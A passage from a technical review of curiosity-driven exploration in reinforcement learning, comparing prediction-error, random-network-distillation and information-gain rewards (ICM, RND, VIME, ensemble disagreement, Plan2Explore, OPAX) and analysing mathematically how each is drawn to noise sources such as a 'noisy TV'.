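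All the agents are limited by the planner, which has no concept of place and so spends many simulations on plans like "left, right, left, right". It also can't see beyond six steps. Even an agent that knew the true maze collected less reward than the best possible policy. Aslanides concluded that such an agent needs about 400 simulations per step to do reasonably well, and that one which also has to learn the maze needs more, so 600 is not generous. The planner already takes up well over 99% of the running time, which is one reason the mazes are so small. Small mazes make any agent look better at exploring, since even a simple strategy will often cover most of a 10 × 10 grid. Every run used the same maze, so averaging over 50 runs reduces the effect of randomness in the planner and the dispenser but doesn't show how the agents would compare in a maze with a different layout.

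### The surprise-seekers collected more reward

In this maze, the dispenser is the only source of both noise and reward, and an agent stuck on it receives reward three times in four. Aslanides therefore wondered whether the surprise-seekers, Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA, might collect a lot of reward by accident. He compared them with AIξ, the Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward under its mixture, and gave all three the location model, the same prior and the same planner settings. Both surprise-seekers collected clearly more reward than AIξ.

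He found this perplexing, because AIξ should be the best possible reward-seeker for its model and prior. One possibility was that the planner finds sources of entropy more easily than sources of reward, but the result was similar when he repeated the experiment with 2,000 simulations per step for AIξ, well above what the other agents had. The other possibility was a bug that affects only reward-seeking agents, which he also thought implausible because the agents differ by a single line of code. He left the question open.

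The theoretical guarantee may be weaker here than it looks. AIξ is optimal on average over its prior for the dispenser's location, but the dispenser was in the same corner in all 50 runs. An agent whose search order happens to suit that corner can beat AIξ there. Runs with the dispenser in many different places would test this.

Another reason for caution about AIξ's results is that two reports of them conflict. In the thesis, Aslanides reports that AIξ collected considerably less reward with the tile-by-tile model than with the location model. A year later, Aslanides and colleagues reported that it did significantly better with the tile-by-tile model, with the same grid size, payout probability, number of simulations and planning horizon. The exploration figures for the three knowledge-seeking agents don't depend on AIξ, but they come from the same planner.

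## Deep reinforcement learning that rewards prediction error

An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixel values at every step, too many for it to keep exact beliefs about the game as the AIXIjs agents did about their mazes. Deep reinforcement learning usually replaces those beliefs with a neural network that predicts what the agent will see next. A second network, the policy, chooses the actions and is rewarded when the prediction is wrong.

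### From prediction to reward

The agent computes its reward for one step as follows:

1. An encoder, which is also a neural network, turns the current observation x into a shorter list of numbers, φ(x). These numbers are its features.
2. The agent takes an action a, and the next observation x′ arrives. The encoder turns it into φ(x′).
3. A forward model f predicts φ(x′) from φ(x) and a.
4. The agent receives the squared error, ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖², as its intrinsic reward.

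If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.7) and the actual features are (0.5, 0.3), the reward is the squared error, 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Training adjusts the forward model to reduce this error and the policy to increase it. A corridor that the agent has walked many times yields little reward, so the policy shifts to places where the forward model still predicts poorly.

In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues define the reward as −log p, the Shannon utility, where p is the probability the model gave to the observed features. They assume that the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, which turns −log p into the squared error, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. Shannon-KSA's mixture spreads out over a random source and narrows over a predictable one, but a curve of fixed width can't do either.

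In a random environment, even a perfect model's squared error includes a noise term, which here is the variance of the features. The encoder therefore determines which noise the agent is rewarded for, and how much.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The simplest choice is to predict raw pixels, without an encoder. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, illustrate the problem with an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will go, so the error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. The paper argues for features that represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it from outside its control, such as a car driven by someone else.

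Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) obtains such features from a side task. An inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this prediction, and the forward model predicts in the resulting feature space. In their 3D navigation tests, the encoder reduced four greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels, or 7,056 brightness values, to 288 features.

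*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out that only the inverse model's error trains the encoder in this design. If the forward model's error trained it too, the encoder could reduce that error to zero by giving every observation the same features, and only the inverse model would prevent this. The paper also notes that the policy has a separate encoder, so ICM filters the reward but not what the policy sees.

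Suppose the agent's view contains a doorway and a screen of static. When the agent turns left, the doorway moves right in the image, so comparing its position in the two frames reveals the action. The static changes the same way whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help predict the action. Training therefore strengthens features that track the doorway but not features that track the static.

An approaching car doesn't help predict which way the agent turned either, so training doesn't preserve it in the features, even though Pathak and colleagues wanted it represented. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible drawback, because the features may miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

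Pathak and colleagues tested the filter in a nine-room map in VizDoom, a 3D environment based on the game Doom. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a vest at least 270 steps away. When they replaced 40% of the image with white noise, ICM still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels had solved the task without the noise but did much worse with it.

The noise in this test covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so on average it added about the same amount to the pixel error in every room. This made the useful part of the reward hard to pick out, but gave the agent no reason to prefer one place over another. The agent's actions also had no effect on the noise. ICM's success shows that its encoder can ignore this kind of noise, but the test had no television where the agent could get stuck.

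### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features in environments without any task reward:

- **Pixels**, with no encoder.
- **Random features**, from a network whose weights stay at their random starting values.
- **Autoencoder features**, from a network trained to compress images so that it can reconstruct them.
- **Inverse dynamics features**, from ICM's side task.

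The agent that used raw pixels did badly in every environment. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse dynamics features and were somewhat unstable. The agent with inverse dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and the agent with random features did so in 70%, though neither received game points as reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that curiosity leads to progress.

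They did not observe the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 at the goal. An agent with only this reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, using either random or inverse dynamics features, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

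Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed "drastically" with both kinds of features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. Once these agents had found the goal, the task reward could also draw them away from the television.

Random features unsurprisingly failed, because a random network passes on much of the image. The failure of the inverse dynamics features is more surprising, since ICM had ignored white noise a year earlier. *CIG* (2026), which uses ICM as a baseline, describes ICM's encoder as retaining only the part of the observation that the agent's actions can affect. That part includes the picture on the television once the agent has a remote control.

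The inverse model can recognize that the agent pressed the button only if the features contain enough about the picture to show that it changed. Suppose the encoder reduces the picture to one of k equally likely values. A press leaves the value unchanged with probability 1/k, and the inverse model then can't tell it from doing nothing. With two values it misses half the presses, and with ten it misses one in ten. Better guesses therefore require a more detailed description of the picture, but the forward model can't predict any of those details. As a result, the same training that removes the static from the reward can add prediction error from the television.

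Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or information hidden from the agent can cause the same problem in an environment that isn't random, by leaving prediction errors that never go away.

Later the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found a similar trap in an ordinary game. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, they trained a forward-model agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. They used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up oscillating between two rooms, because at the boundary it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across.

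If the step crosses into the other room with probability p, and the features of the two rooms are a distance D apart, the best possible prediction still has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)D². In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, so D is small. At the boundary, it determines which room fills the screen, so D is large. The agent had found the place where randomness changes what it sees the most. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a curiosity reward.

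### Random Network Distillation

The same paper proposes a reward that doesn't involve predicting the future. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent has collected and tries to produce the same numbers. The reward for an observation x is the squared difference between their outputs:

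reward = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The target's output is meaningless and only gives the predictor something to learn about every observation. The predictor should do better on observations similar to those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the predictor trained on more images of that digit.

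"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. The error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from the first cause. Random network distillation (RND) removes randomness from the answer, because the same image always has the same target output. It also avoids the capacity problem, because the designer can choose a predictor network able to represent the target.

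An agent rewarded for its forward model's prediction error never stops earning reward from coin flips. An RND agent sees only two images, heads and tails, and its reward shrinks towards zero as its predictor learns to match the target on both, even though the agent still can't predict the next flip. The reward at the boundary between two rooms shrinks in the same way once both rooms are familiar.

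On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points, above both the forward-model agent and the human average of 4,753. RND beat the forward-model agent by even more on Private Eye, 8,666 points to 33, but only narrowly on Venture, 1,859 to 1,712.

Once the RND agent had collected all the reward it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them and the predictor still predicts them poorly.

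### Images that never repeat

RND's protection against the coin depends on the agent seeing the same images again. A screen of 200 pixels, each black or white at random, has 2²⁰⁰ possible images, about 10⁶⁰, so the agent will never see the same one twice. The target's output for each image is fixed, but the predictor has not trained on that image. Its error comes from a lack of similar training examples, which is what RND is designed to reward.

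How long the error on noise lasts depends on how much the predictor learns about new noise images from old ones. Suppose the target only computed a fixed weighted sum of d pixel values, each independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. After thorough training on n noise images, the expected squared error on a new one would be about 1 − n/d of its starting value. With 200 pixels, half the error would remain after 100 images. A real target is a deep network with a much more complicated response, so the error can take far longer to disappear. Views along one corridor closely resemble each other, so training on a few of them reduces the error on the rest.

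At the noisy screen, the predictor learns how an arbitrary network responds to noise. As with the 256-symbol source, the agent can reduce its uncertainty, but what it learns is not worth knowing.

Normalizing the reward can keep the screen attractive even while its error falls. Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of how much the agent's intrinsic returns vary, to keep it on a consistent scale. If every error shrinks by half, the division eventually restores the rewards to about their old size. The screen can therefore still attract the agent if its error is larger than the errors elsewhere, however small it has become.

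Later tests found that RND does get drawn to fresh noise. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave its agent a portable television that showed a new image of white noise each time the agent chose to watch it. RND's reward was highest when the agent watched the television. Of the curiosity methods tested, only the paper's own extension of RND scored higher than an agent with no curiosity reward (0.9 against 0.85), and that extension was also drawn mainly to the television.

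*Curiosity-Critic* separates the effect of the noise from the effect of the method. In its 30 × 30 grid, each cell shows the agent 200 black-or-white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid shows the same pixels on every visit, while the pixels in the other half are random every time. A network learns to predict what each cell shows, and the experiment measures its error on the unchanging half after 35,000 steps. One version of RND receives the pixels as input, and another the agent's position.

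| What guides the agent | Final error on the unchanging half |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, with the pixels as input | 6.84 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| RND, with the position as input | 2.22 |

A network that had learned nothing and guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. The agent guided by raw prediction error therefore did no better than if it had never seen the unchanging half, and RND with pixels did only slightly better. RND with positions avoided this failure because the grid has only 900 positions and the agent keeps returning to them. Even so, it barely beat random movement, by less than the variation between the random agent's five runs. A designer can use this version only if they already know which part of the input is free of noise.

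### Noise in the scene and noise the agent can switch on

Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, which is already present in the environment, from action-triggered noise, which the agent switches on. The tests so far use both kinds. The white noise in the VizDoom images and the random half of the grid are state noise, and the television with a remote control is action-triggered noise.

ICM should handle action-triggered noise differently from noise the agent doesn't control, because only action-triggered noise helps the inverse model identify the action. RND cannot distinguish them, because its reward depends only on the observation and not on what caused it. Action-triggered noise is easier for any curious agent to get, though, because the agent can press a button in any room, while a noisy wall attracts it only where it can see the wall.

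In 2025, Hou and colleagues compared their own method, which rewards learning progress, with several existing ones, including ICM and RND, in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. For state noise, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels at every step. For action-triggered noise, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. They report that all the existing methods covered less of the maze with noise than without it, especially when the noise was action-triggered, though the drop wasn't always severe. Averaged over the clean maze and the two noisy ones, the best existing method visited about 1,252 places, compared with 1,348 for theirs.

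They give exact figures for individual methods in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers when set above zero.

| Reward | Clean version | With the noise control | Relative drop |
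|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |

The inverse dynamics agent explored twice as much as RND without noise but less than half as much with noise. This fits the argument about the remote control and shows that the problem also occurs with televisions that don't always show a picture. The encoder could have registered only that the readings had turned random, which the forward model could have predicted from the action. The result suggests that training doesn't reliably find such a minimal encoding.

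Some of the drop is unrelated to curiosity, because the control freezes the car. An agent that set it at random would lose about half its steps and cover less ground even if the noise didn't attract it. The table doesn't separate that loss from the effect of the attraction, but the loss would apply to both agents, so it can't explain why one fell so much further.

ICM and RND remain useful without added noise. In Lava Crossing, a small maze with deadly tiles, Hou and colleagues found that ICM did as well as their own method, and both clearly beat the other baselines. RND made progress on Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed 50 million steps to match a score that their method reached in 20 million.

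## Deep reinforcement learning that estimates information gain

ICM and RND reward an agent for prediction errors. Other designers also used neural networks but tried to reward changes in the agent's beliefs, as KL-KSA does. In their agents, a hypothesis is one complete setting of the network's weights, and the posterior is a probability distribution over all such settings. Even a small network has thousands of weights, so nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Each method uses a simpler approximation, and the proof that known noise yields no information holds only to the extent that the approximation behaves like the exact posterior.

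### A bell curve for every weight

*VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), by Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), was the first paper to bring information gain to deep reinforcement learning. Its network predicts the next state and stores a bell curve, described by a mean and a spread, for every weight instead of a single value. Together these curves approximate the posterior over the weights. The method is called "variational" because training adjusts the curves to be as close as possible to the true posterior.

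After each transition, the agent computes its reward as follows:

1. It works out how far one learning step on this transition alone would move the bell curves.
2. It takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the moved curves from the old ones. This is the realised change in belief, not the expected one.
3. It divides the result by a typical value, based on the median divergences of recent trajectories.
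4. It multiplies the quotient by a constant η and adds it to the task reward.

A network with a single weight shows how noise enters. Suppose the weight is itself the prediction, with mean m and variance v, and the network assumes that observations x have noise variance s. The part of the divergence that comes from moving the mean is then proportional to

v · (x − m)² / s².

The reward is therefore the squared prediction error multiplied by the agent's remaining uncertainty about the weight. After n observations of the same source, v should be about s/n, and the average squared error is about s. The s cancels, so the reward shrinks like 1/n whatever the noise variance. If the network assumes a noise variance of 1 when the real one is 100, the variances don't cancel, and the reward from the noise is 100 times too large, though it still shrinks as n grows.

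A second leak comes from giving each weight its own separate bell curve, which ignores any relationship between weights. Suppose an agent has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1. The prediction at place A is their sum, the prediction at place B is their difference, and the noise variance is 0.01. The agent visits A once. That observation tells it a lot about the sum and nothing about the difference, but separate bell curves cannot express this. The closest ones have a variance of 1/101 for each weight, which gives the following values for the next observation:

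| Place | Information gain with the exact posterior | Information gain with separate bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| A, visited once | 0.35 nats | 0.55 nats |
| B, never visited | 2.65 nats | 0.55 nats |

The approximation overestimates the information gain at the familiar place, A, and greatly underestimates it at the new place, B, so the agent can no longer tell them apart. Researchers often call such posteriors over-confident, which is true at B, but at A the approximation is not confident enough. If A is a noise source, its reward therefore lasts longer than it should.

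*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) provides some evidence that this matters in practice. The researchers replaced VIME's separate bell curve for each weight with a distribution that keeps some of the correlations between weights, and exploration improved considerably on all three tasks. They credited the better model of uncertainty because the rest of the agent was the same.

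Dividing by a typical value causes a third problem. Houthooft and colleagues did this to emphasize relative differences, but, like RND's normalization, it keeps the bonus for a typical step at about η, however little the agent still has to learn. A noise source that yields more information gain than a typical step will therefore keep attracting the agent even when that gain has become tiny.

The original experiments don't show how much these leaks matter, because none of them included a source of random percepts. Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks, such as driving a car out of a valley, with a reward only on success. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its controls almost never reached the goal, and an agent rewarded for squared prediction error did not do well either. VIME succeeded in most runs. In a separate demonstration, they trained the network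 on simple data and then introduced data from outside the familiar range. The divergence rose sharply and faded as the network learned the new data, which is the right response to novelty but does not show how the network responds to noise.

### Five networks in place of a posterior

Training several ordinary networks is simpler. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models to predict the features of the next observation. Each started from different random weights and trained on its own random sample of the agent's data, drawn with replacement. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

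reward = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fᵢ is model i's prediction, and f̄ is the average prediction of all five models. This ensemble disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can compute it before acting.

The models disagree in unfamiliar places because training has not yet corrected their different starting weights, and they agree in familiar places because they have learned the same thing. If the outcome is random, each model learns to predict its average, so all five end up with nearly the same prediction, even though each is still wrong about the next outcome. For a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1, the squared error stays at 0.25 while the disagreement falls to about 0.0025 after 100 flips.

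Pathak and colleagues also considered outcomes that are deterministic but too complicated to learn, such as how each key moves when a robot pushes a bunch of keys. A reward for prediction error could keep the robot at the keys forever. With an ensemble, the reward disappears once the five models predict similar averages. But models with the same limitations can also make the same wrong prediction, even when more exploration would have corrected it.

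Pathak and colleagues tested disagreement with three kinds of noise, and gave the results as curves:

- **Random digits.** The agent saw a handwritten 0 or 1. A 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error kept rewarding the 1s more, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both.
- **The television with a remote control.** In a copy of the maze that Burda and colleagues had used, disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the television and better with it. The agent also earned a task reward at the goal.
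- **Sticky actions.** In Atari games with sticky actions, where the paper puts the odds of a repeat at one half, disagreement outperformed earlier methods. In Pong it started more slowly but ended with a higher score.

The digit test is the cleanest of the three, but it measured only the rewards. Each episode had one step, so the agent could not leave the noise or return to it. In the other two tests, disagreement coped with noise better than prediction error did, but this doesn't show that it is immune. Neither test shows how much time the agent spent on the noise.

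In the Atari tests, the researchers also tried replacing the ensemble with a single network that randomly switches off some of its units (dropout), which needs less computation. They measured uncertainty by the variation between its predictions. With sticky actions, this did worse than an ensemble of five networks, and the researchers suggested that dropout may not estimate uncertainty well.

They also trained a real robot arm to explore objects on a table. It touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The researchers added no noise beyond what a real robot already faces. The two curious agents also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

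### Loud noise and quiet novelty

Disagreement falls to zero on noise, but more slowly when the noise has higher variance.

Suppose a place returns one number, which is a fixed average plus Gaussian noise of variance s. The agent knows s but starts with no idea of the average. After n readings, its belief about the average has variance s/n. If the members of an ensemble are random draws from that belief, their disagreement is also about s/n. The information gain from the next reading compares this variance with the noise, as in the formula for Piray's model:

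information gain = ½ · ln(1 + (s/n)/s) = ½ · ln(1 + 1/n) nats.

The noise variance cancels. The table compares a loud source that the agent has read 100 times with a quiet one that it has read once. Its first row is the expected squared prediction error, s + s/n.

| Reward | Loud and familiar (s = 100, n = 100) | Quiet and new (s = 0.01, n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 101 | 0.02 |
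| Ensemble disagreement | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Information gain | 0.005 nats | 0.35 nats |

Disagreement is 100 times higher for the loud source, although the agent has 70 times as much to learn from the quiet one. The agent would need 10,000 readings of the loud source to reduce that source's disagreement to 0.01. After that, one more reading of the quiet source would halve its disagreement, and the agent would return to the loud source.

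An agent that always goes where disagreement is highest keeps s/n about equal everywhere, so it visits each place in proportion to the noise variance there. In this example, it reads the loud source 10,000 times for every reading of the quiet one, whereas an agent that follows information gain reads both equally often. Disagreement is still better than prediction error, with which the agent would never return to the quiet source at all.

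This allocation suits a designer who wants to know every average to the same absolute accuracy, because noisier sources need more readings. It wastes readings if the noisy source is a broken television. It also depends on units, as squared error does. Multiplying a signal by 255 multiplies its disagreement by 65,025 but leaves its information gain unchanged.

The calculation is less reliable for places with few or no readings. Sampling with replacement from a single reading always gives the same reading, so after one visit the models disagree only because their starting weights differ. Before the first visit, those weights can make a place very attractive. If the models' starting predictions have a variance of 1, an unvisited quiet place scores 1.0, while the loud source scores only 0.5 after 100 readings because the starting beliefs also reduce its variance. The agent would therefore look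 at the quiet place once before the noise became more attractive again.

### When a fixed noise variance reverses the ranking

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) justified disagreement as an exploration reward in terms of information gain in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent, Plan2Explore, learns a compact model of its environment from images and trains its exploration policy on futures simulated with that model. Five small networks each predict the next image's features, a list of 1,024 numbers, and the reward is the variance across their predictions.

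Sekar and colleagues start from the expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Each of their five networks predicts a bell curve of fixed width, so the second term is the same everywhere and can't affect the agent's choices. The first term grows as the five curves move apart, but it has no simple formula, so they use the variance of the curves' centres instead.

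The subtracted term is the one that removes noise from KL-KSA's utility. If it is constant, the agent treats every place as equally noisy. Sekar and colleagues write that the approach also works when the noise varies between states, and that it then measures the information gain about the average prediction. The two sources above show what can go wrong. If the agent assumes a noise variance of 1 everywhere, it computes the gain as ½ · ln(1 + disagreement):

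| Source | True information gain | Gain computed with an assumed noise variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loud and familiar | 0.005 nats | 0.35 nats |
| Quiet and new | 0.35 nats | 0.005 nats |

The assumption swaps the two values exactly. Sekar and colleagues are right that the reward eventually vanishes on noise, because the five networks converge on the same average, but until then the reward can rank places in the wrong order.

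"Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models" tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, using only camera images. After exploring without any task reward, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward throughout, and it generally did better than earlier exploration methods. The tasks had no added noise, so these results support using disagreement to find new situations but do not show how it responds to noise.

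A later benchmark of exploration methods, *URLB* (2021), lists resistance to the noisy-TV problem as an advantage of disagreement, provided the agent has already explored the noise thoroughly. If the noise is loud, that exploration can take up most of the agent's training.

### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

The remedy is to let the estimated noise differ between places. Each network in the ensemble then predicts a variance as well as an average, and the agent computes both entropies:

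expected gain ≈ Ent(average of the predictions) − average of Ent(each prediction)

An agent with an ensemble of networks can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their predictions as its reward. This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every network predicts the same wide distribution over a noisy source, the two entropies are equal and the reward is zero. Pranav Shyam, Wojciech Jaśkowski and Faustino Gomez used this reward in their 2019 agent MAX (Model-Based Active Exploration), which planned ahead for information instead of waiting for surprises. MAX worked with short lists of numbers that describe the state, so Sekar and colleagues had to adapt it to images for their comparison.

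This measure treats an ensemble of M networks as a posterior with M hypotheses, so the agent can learn at most which of them is right. The reward therefore can't exceed ln M, which is 1.61 nats for five networks and 2.30 for ten. When the networks predict many features, small disagreements add up, and places that differ greatly in how much the agent could learn there may all score close to the limit. A noisy place where the networks disagree can then score as high as unexplored territory.

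A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly. For a single Gaussian variable, the standard error of the estimate is 71% of the true variance with five networks and 47% with ten. Averaging over many features reduces this error only if the features are reasonably independent. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* used ensembles of five to ten networks and found no appreciable improvement beyond ten, but its environments were small.

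The paper also compares ensembles with Gaussian processes, which compute an exact posterior over functions when the noise is Gaussian but become very slow with large amounts of data, so the researchers used a faster approximation. In a chain of 50 states with a large reward only at the far end, the Gaussian process explored only slightly better than the ensemble, which is some evidence that the ensemble's estimates are good in a small environment. A second test used a chain of 100 states, but the main text describes it as noisy and the appendix as noise-free, so it isn't clear evidence either way.

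*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* treats the noise more directly. Its algorithm, OPAX, divides the model's uncertainty about each number in the state by the noise variance and rewards

½ · ln(1 + model variance / noise variance),

summed over all the numbers and all the steps of a plan. For the two sources above, this is exactly ½ · ln(1 + 1/n). The researchers prove that the sum is an upper bound on the information gain from the whole plan, so the gain must vanish when the sum does.

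OPAX must also plan before it knows the environment. It plans as if events will turn out in whichever way yields the most information, within the range that is plausible under its model. This optimism lets the researchers bound how much information the agent loses by planning with an imperfect model. They tested OPAX on simulated robots whose states were described by 2 to 58 numbers.

The designer has to supply OPAX with the noise variance. The main analysis assumes the variance is the same everywhere, though the OPAX paper says the method extends to noise that varies. If the supplied value is too small by a factor of k, the reward after n readings becomes ½ · ln(1 + k/n). With k = 100, the reward takes 100 times as many readings to fall to a given level as it would with the correct value. If the supplied value is too large, the reward for quiet places is too low, and the agent may leave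 them too early.

Networks that learn the noise variance from data don't need it set in advance, but they can still get it wrong. After ten observations of a source, a network can estimate the variance only to within about 45%, even if the mean is already known. If it underestimates the noise, it treats random outcomes as learnable. If it counts errors caused by too little data as noise, the agent stops exploring a place it hasn't yet learned.

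### A proof that the reward vanishes

VIME, MAX and Plan2Explore were introduced without a proof that their bonuses disappear. In 2023, *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* proved that OPAX's bonus disappears when a Gaussian process models the environment, because the model's uncertainty converges to zero. In 2025, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proved that, for an agent with a true posterior over models of its environment, the information gain from a transition converges to zero as the number of observed transitions grows. The value the agent assigns to each state then converges to the state's value for the task alone.

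The proof needs these conditions:

- The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere.
- The prior gives positive weight to models arbitrarily close to the truth. This is the continuous version of KL-KSA's requirement that the true environment be in its class.
- The data can distinguish the true model from others that differ from it by more than a small amount.

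Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true model, and once the agent is certain, another observation can't change its beliefs. The last step of the proof is not rigorous, because it subtracts the entropy of a fully concentrated posterior from itself and obtains zero. For continuous quantities that entropy is minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. The conclusion still holds in the simple Gaussian case, where the gain is ½ · ln(1 + 1/n), which approaches zero as n grows.

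Convergence is much slower when more numbers are needed to describe the state and action. For a certain kind of Gaussian process, the paper gives a rate of n^(−1/(2 + p/α)), where p is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true function is. With α = 2 and constant factors ignored, the rate falls to 0.1 after about 3,200 transitions for three inputs, 10 million for ten inputs and 10⁵² for a hundred. These figures apply to data that the learner didn't choose, and active exploration can sometimes converge faster. For raw images, such a guarantee has no practical value without much stronger assumptions.

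The theorem also doesn't cover the agents in the paper's noise experiments, because those agents use ensembles instead of a true posterior. Its first condition excludes the standard noisy television, because the television is much noisier than the walls around it.

### A mountain car with uneven noise

The same paper directly tests ensembles on uneven noise, using Mountain Car, the valley task from Hou and colleagues' tests, with random noise added to the car's movement. In one version the noise was the same everywhere, and in the other it was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley.

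They first let a randomly acting agent collect data and tracked three possible rewards as the ensemble learned. The expected information gain fell towards zero similarly in both versions, while prediction error and the entropy of the ensemble's prediction levelled off at higher values. The entropy, the neural counterpart of Shannon-KSA's expected utility, was consistently higher when the noise was uneven.

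Next they gave an agent 1,000 steps to explore. It planned by imagining ten futures of 100 steps each, and its intrinsic reward was either information gain or predictive entropy. Each version had 20 runs:

| Intrinsic reward | Runs that reached the goal, even noise | Runs that reached the goal, uneven noise |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

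Information gain did clearly better than entropy in both versions. The gap was seven runs when the noise was the same everywhere, which gave the agent no reason to prefer one place over another, and ten runs when the noise was uneven. With 20 runs per cell, an increase of three could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that information gain guides exploration better than entropy in a noisy environment, but it is weaker evidence that uneven noise was the reason.

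Planning mattered as much as the reward, because an agent whose reward ignores noise can still explore badly. When the noise was even, an agent that received the same information-gain reward but did not imagine futures never reached the goal. An agent rewarded for entropy also never reached it. The paper's later tests, in mazes with a rolling ball and a four-legged robot, measure exploration without a noise source.

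### Random images as inputs

In Mountain Car, the noise changed two numbers that stayed within a small range, so the ensemble soon had plenty of similar examples. A screen of static is harder because the models take each frame as input when predicting the next one. If no frame repeats, every input is new to them, and their predictions can differ for that reason alone.

The linear example for RND also applies to disagreement between models. If each model predicts every pixel of the next frame as a weighted sum of the d pixels in the current one, a fraction of about 1 − n/d of the initial disagreement remains after n random frames. With 10,000 pixels, that is 90% after 1,000 frames. If the models train on different samples of the frames, as in a real ensemble, their predictions should differ even more.

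A better approximation does not remove this leak. With an exact posterior and the correct noise variance, the same linear model still has an information gain of about ½ · ln(1 + d/n) per predicted pixel once n is much larger than d. After a million frames, the agent still gains about 50 nats from each new one. After a million viewings of a noisy picture with a fixed average, it would gain about 0.005 nats from the next. The gain is larger in the first case because the model allows every pixel to depend on every pixel before it, and the agent has to learn separately that each of those 100 million connections is zero.

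KL-KSA avoids this only if its hypotheses already model the static as independent of what came before. Designers rarely build this assumption into a neural network, so the network must learn it from the noise. An encoder that discards the static would help, but Pathak and colleagues used random features in their maze and Atari tests, which preserve much of the image.

Their digit test avoided the problem because the random digits appeared only as outcomes, never as inputs to the next prediction. The maze with the television came closer to raising it, since an agent in front of the screen had to predict from whichever picture was showing. Disagreement did better than prediction error there, but the agent also received a task reward that could draw it away from the screen.

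## Rewards based on learning progress or an estimate of the noise

Approximating a posterior takes a lot of computation, and noise can affect the reward wherever the approximation is poor. Other methods use a single predictive model and try to remove the noise from its prediction error. Some reward the agent only when the error falls. Others estimate the random part of each outcome and either subtract it from the error or give it to the model as an extra input.

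### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward was the prediction error itself. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) write in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that the problem of noise emerged quickly. The first proposed solution, which Schmidhuber also published in 1991, was to reward decreases in error over time. The expected squared error on a fair coin never falls, so the agent gets no reward for trying to predict it. The agent does get a reward while it is learning to predict a corridor, but the reward stops once it has learned.

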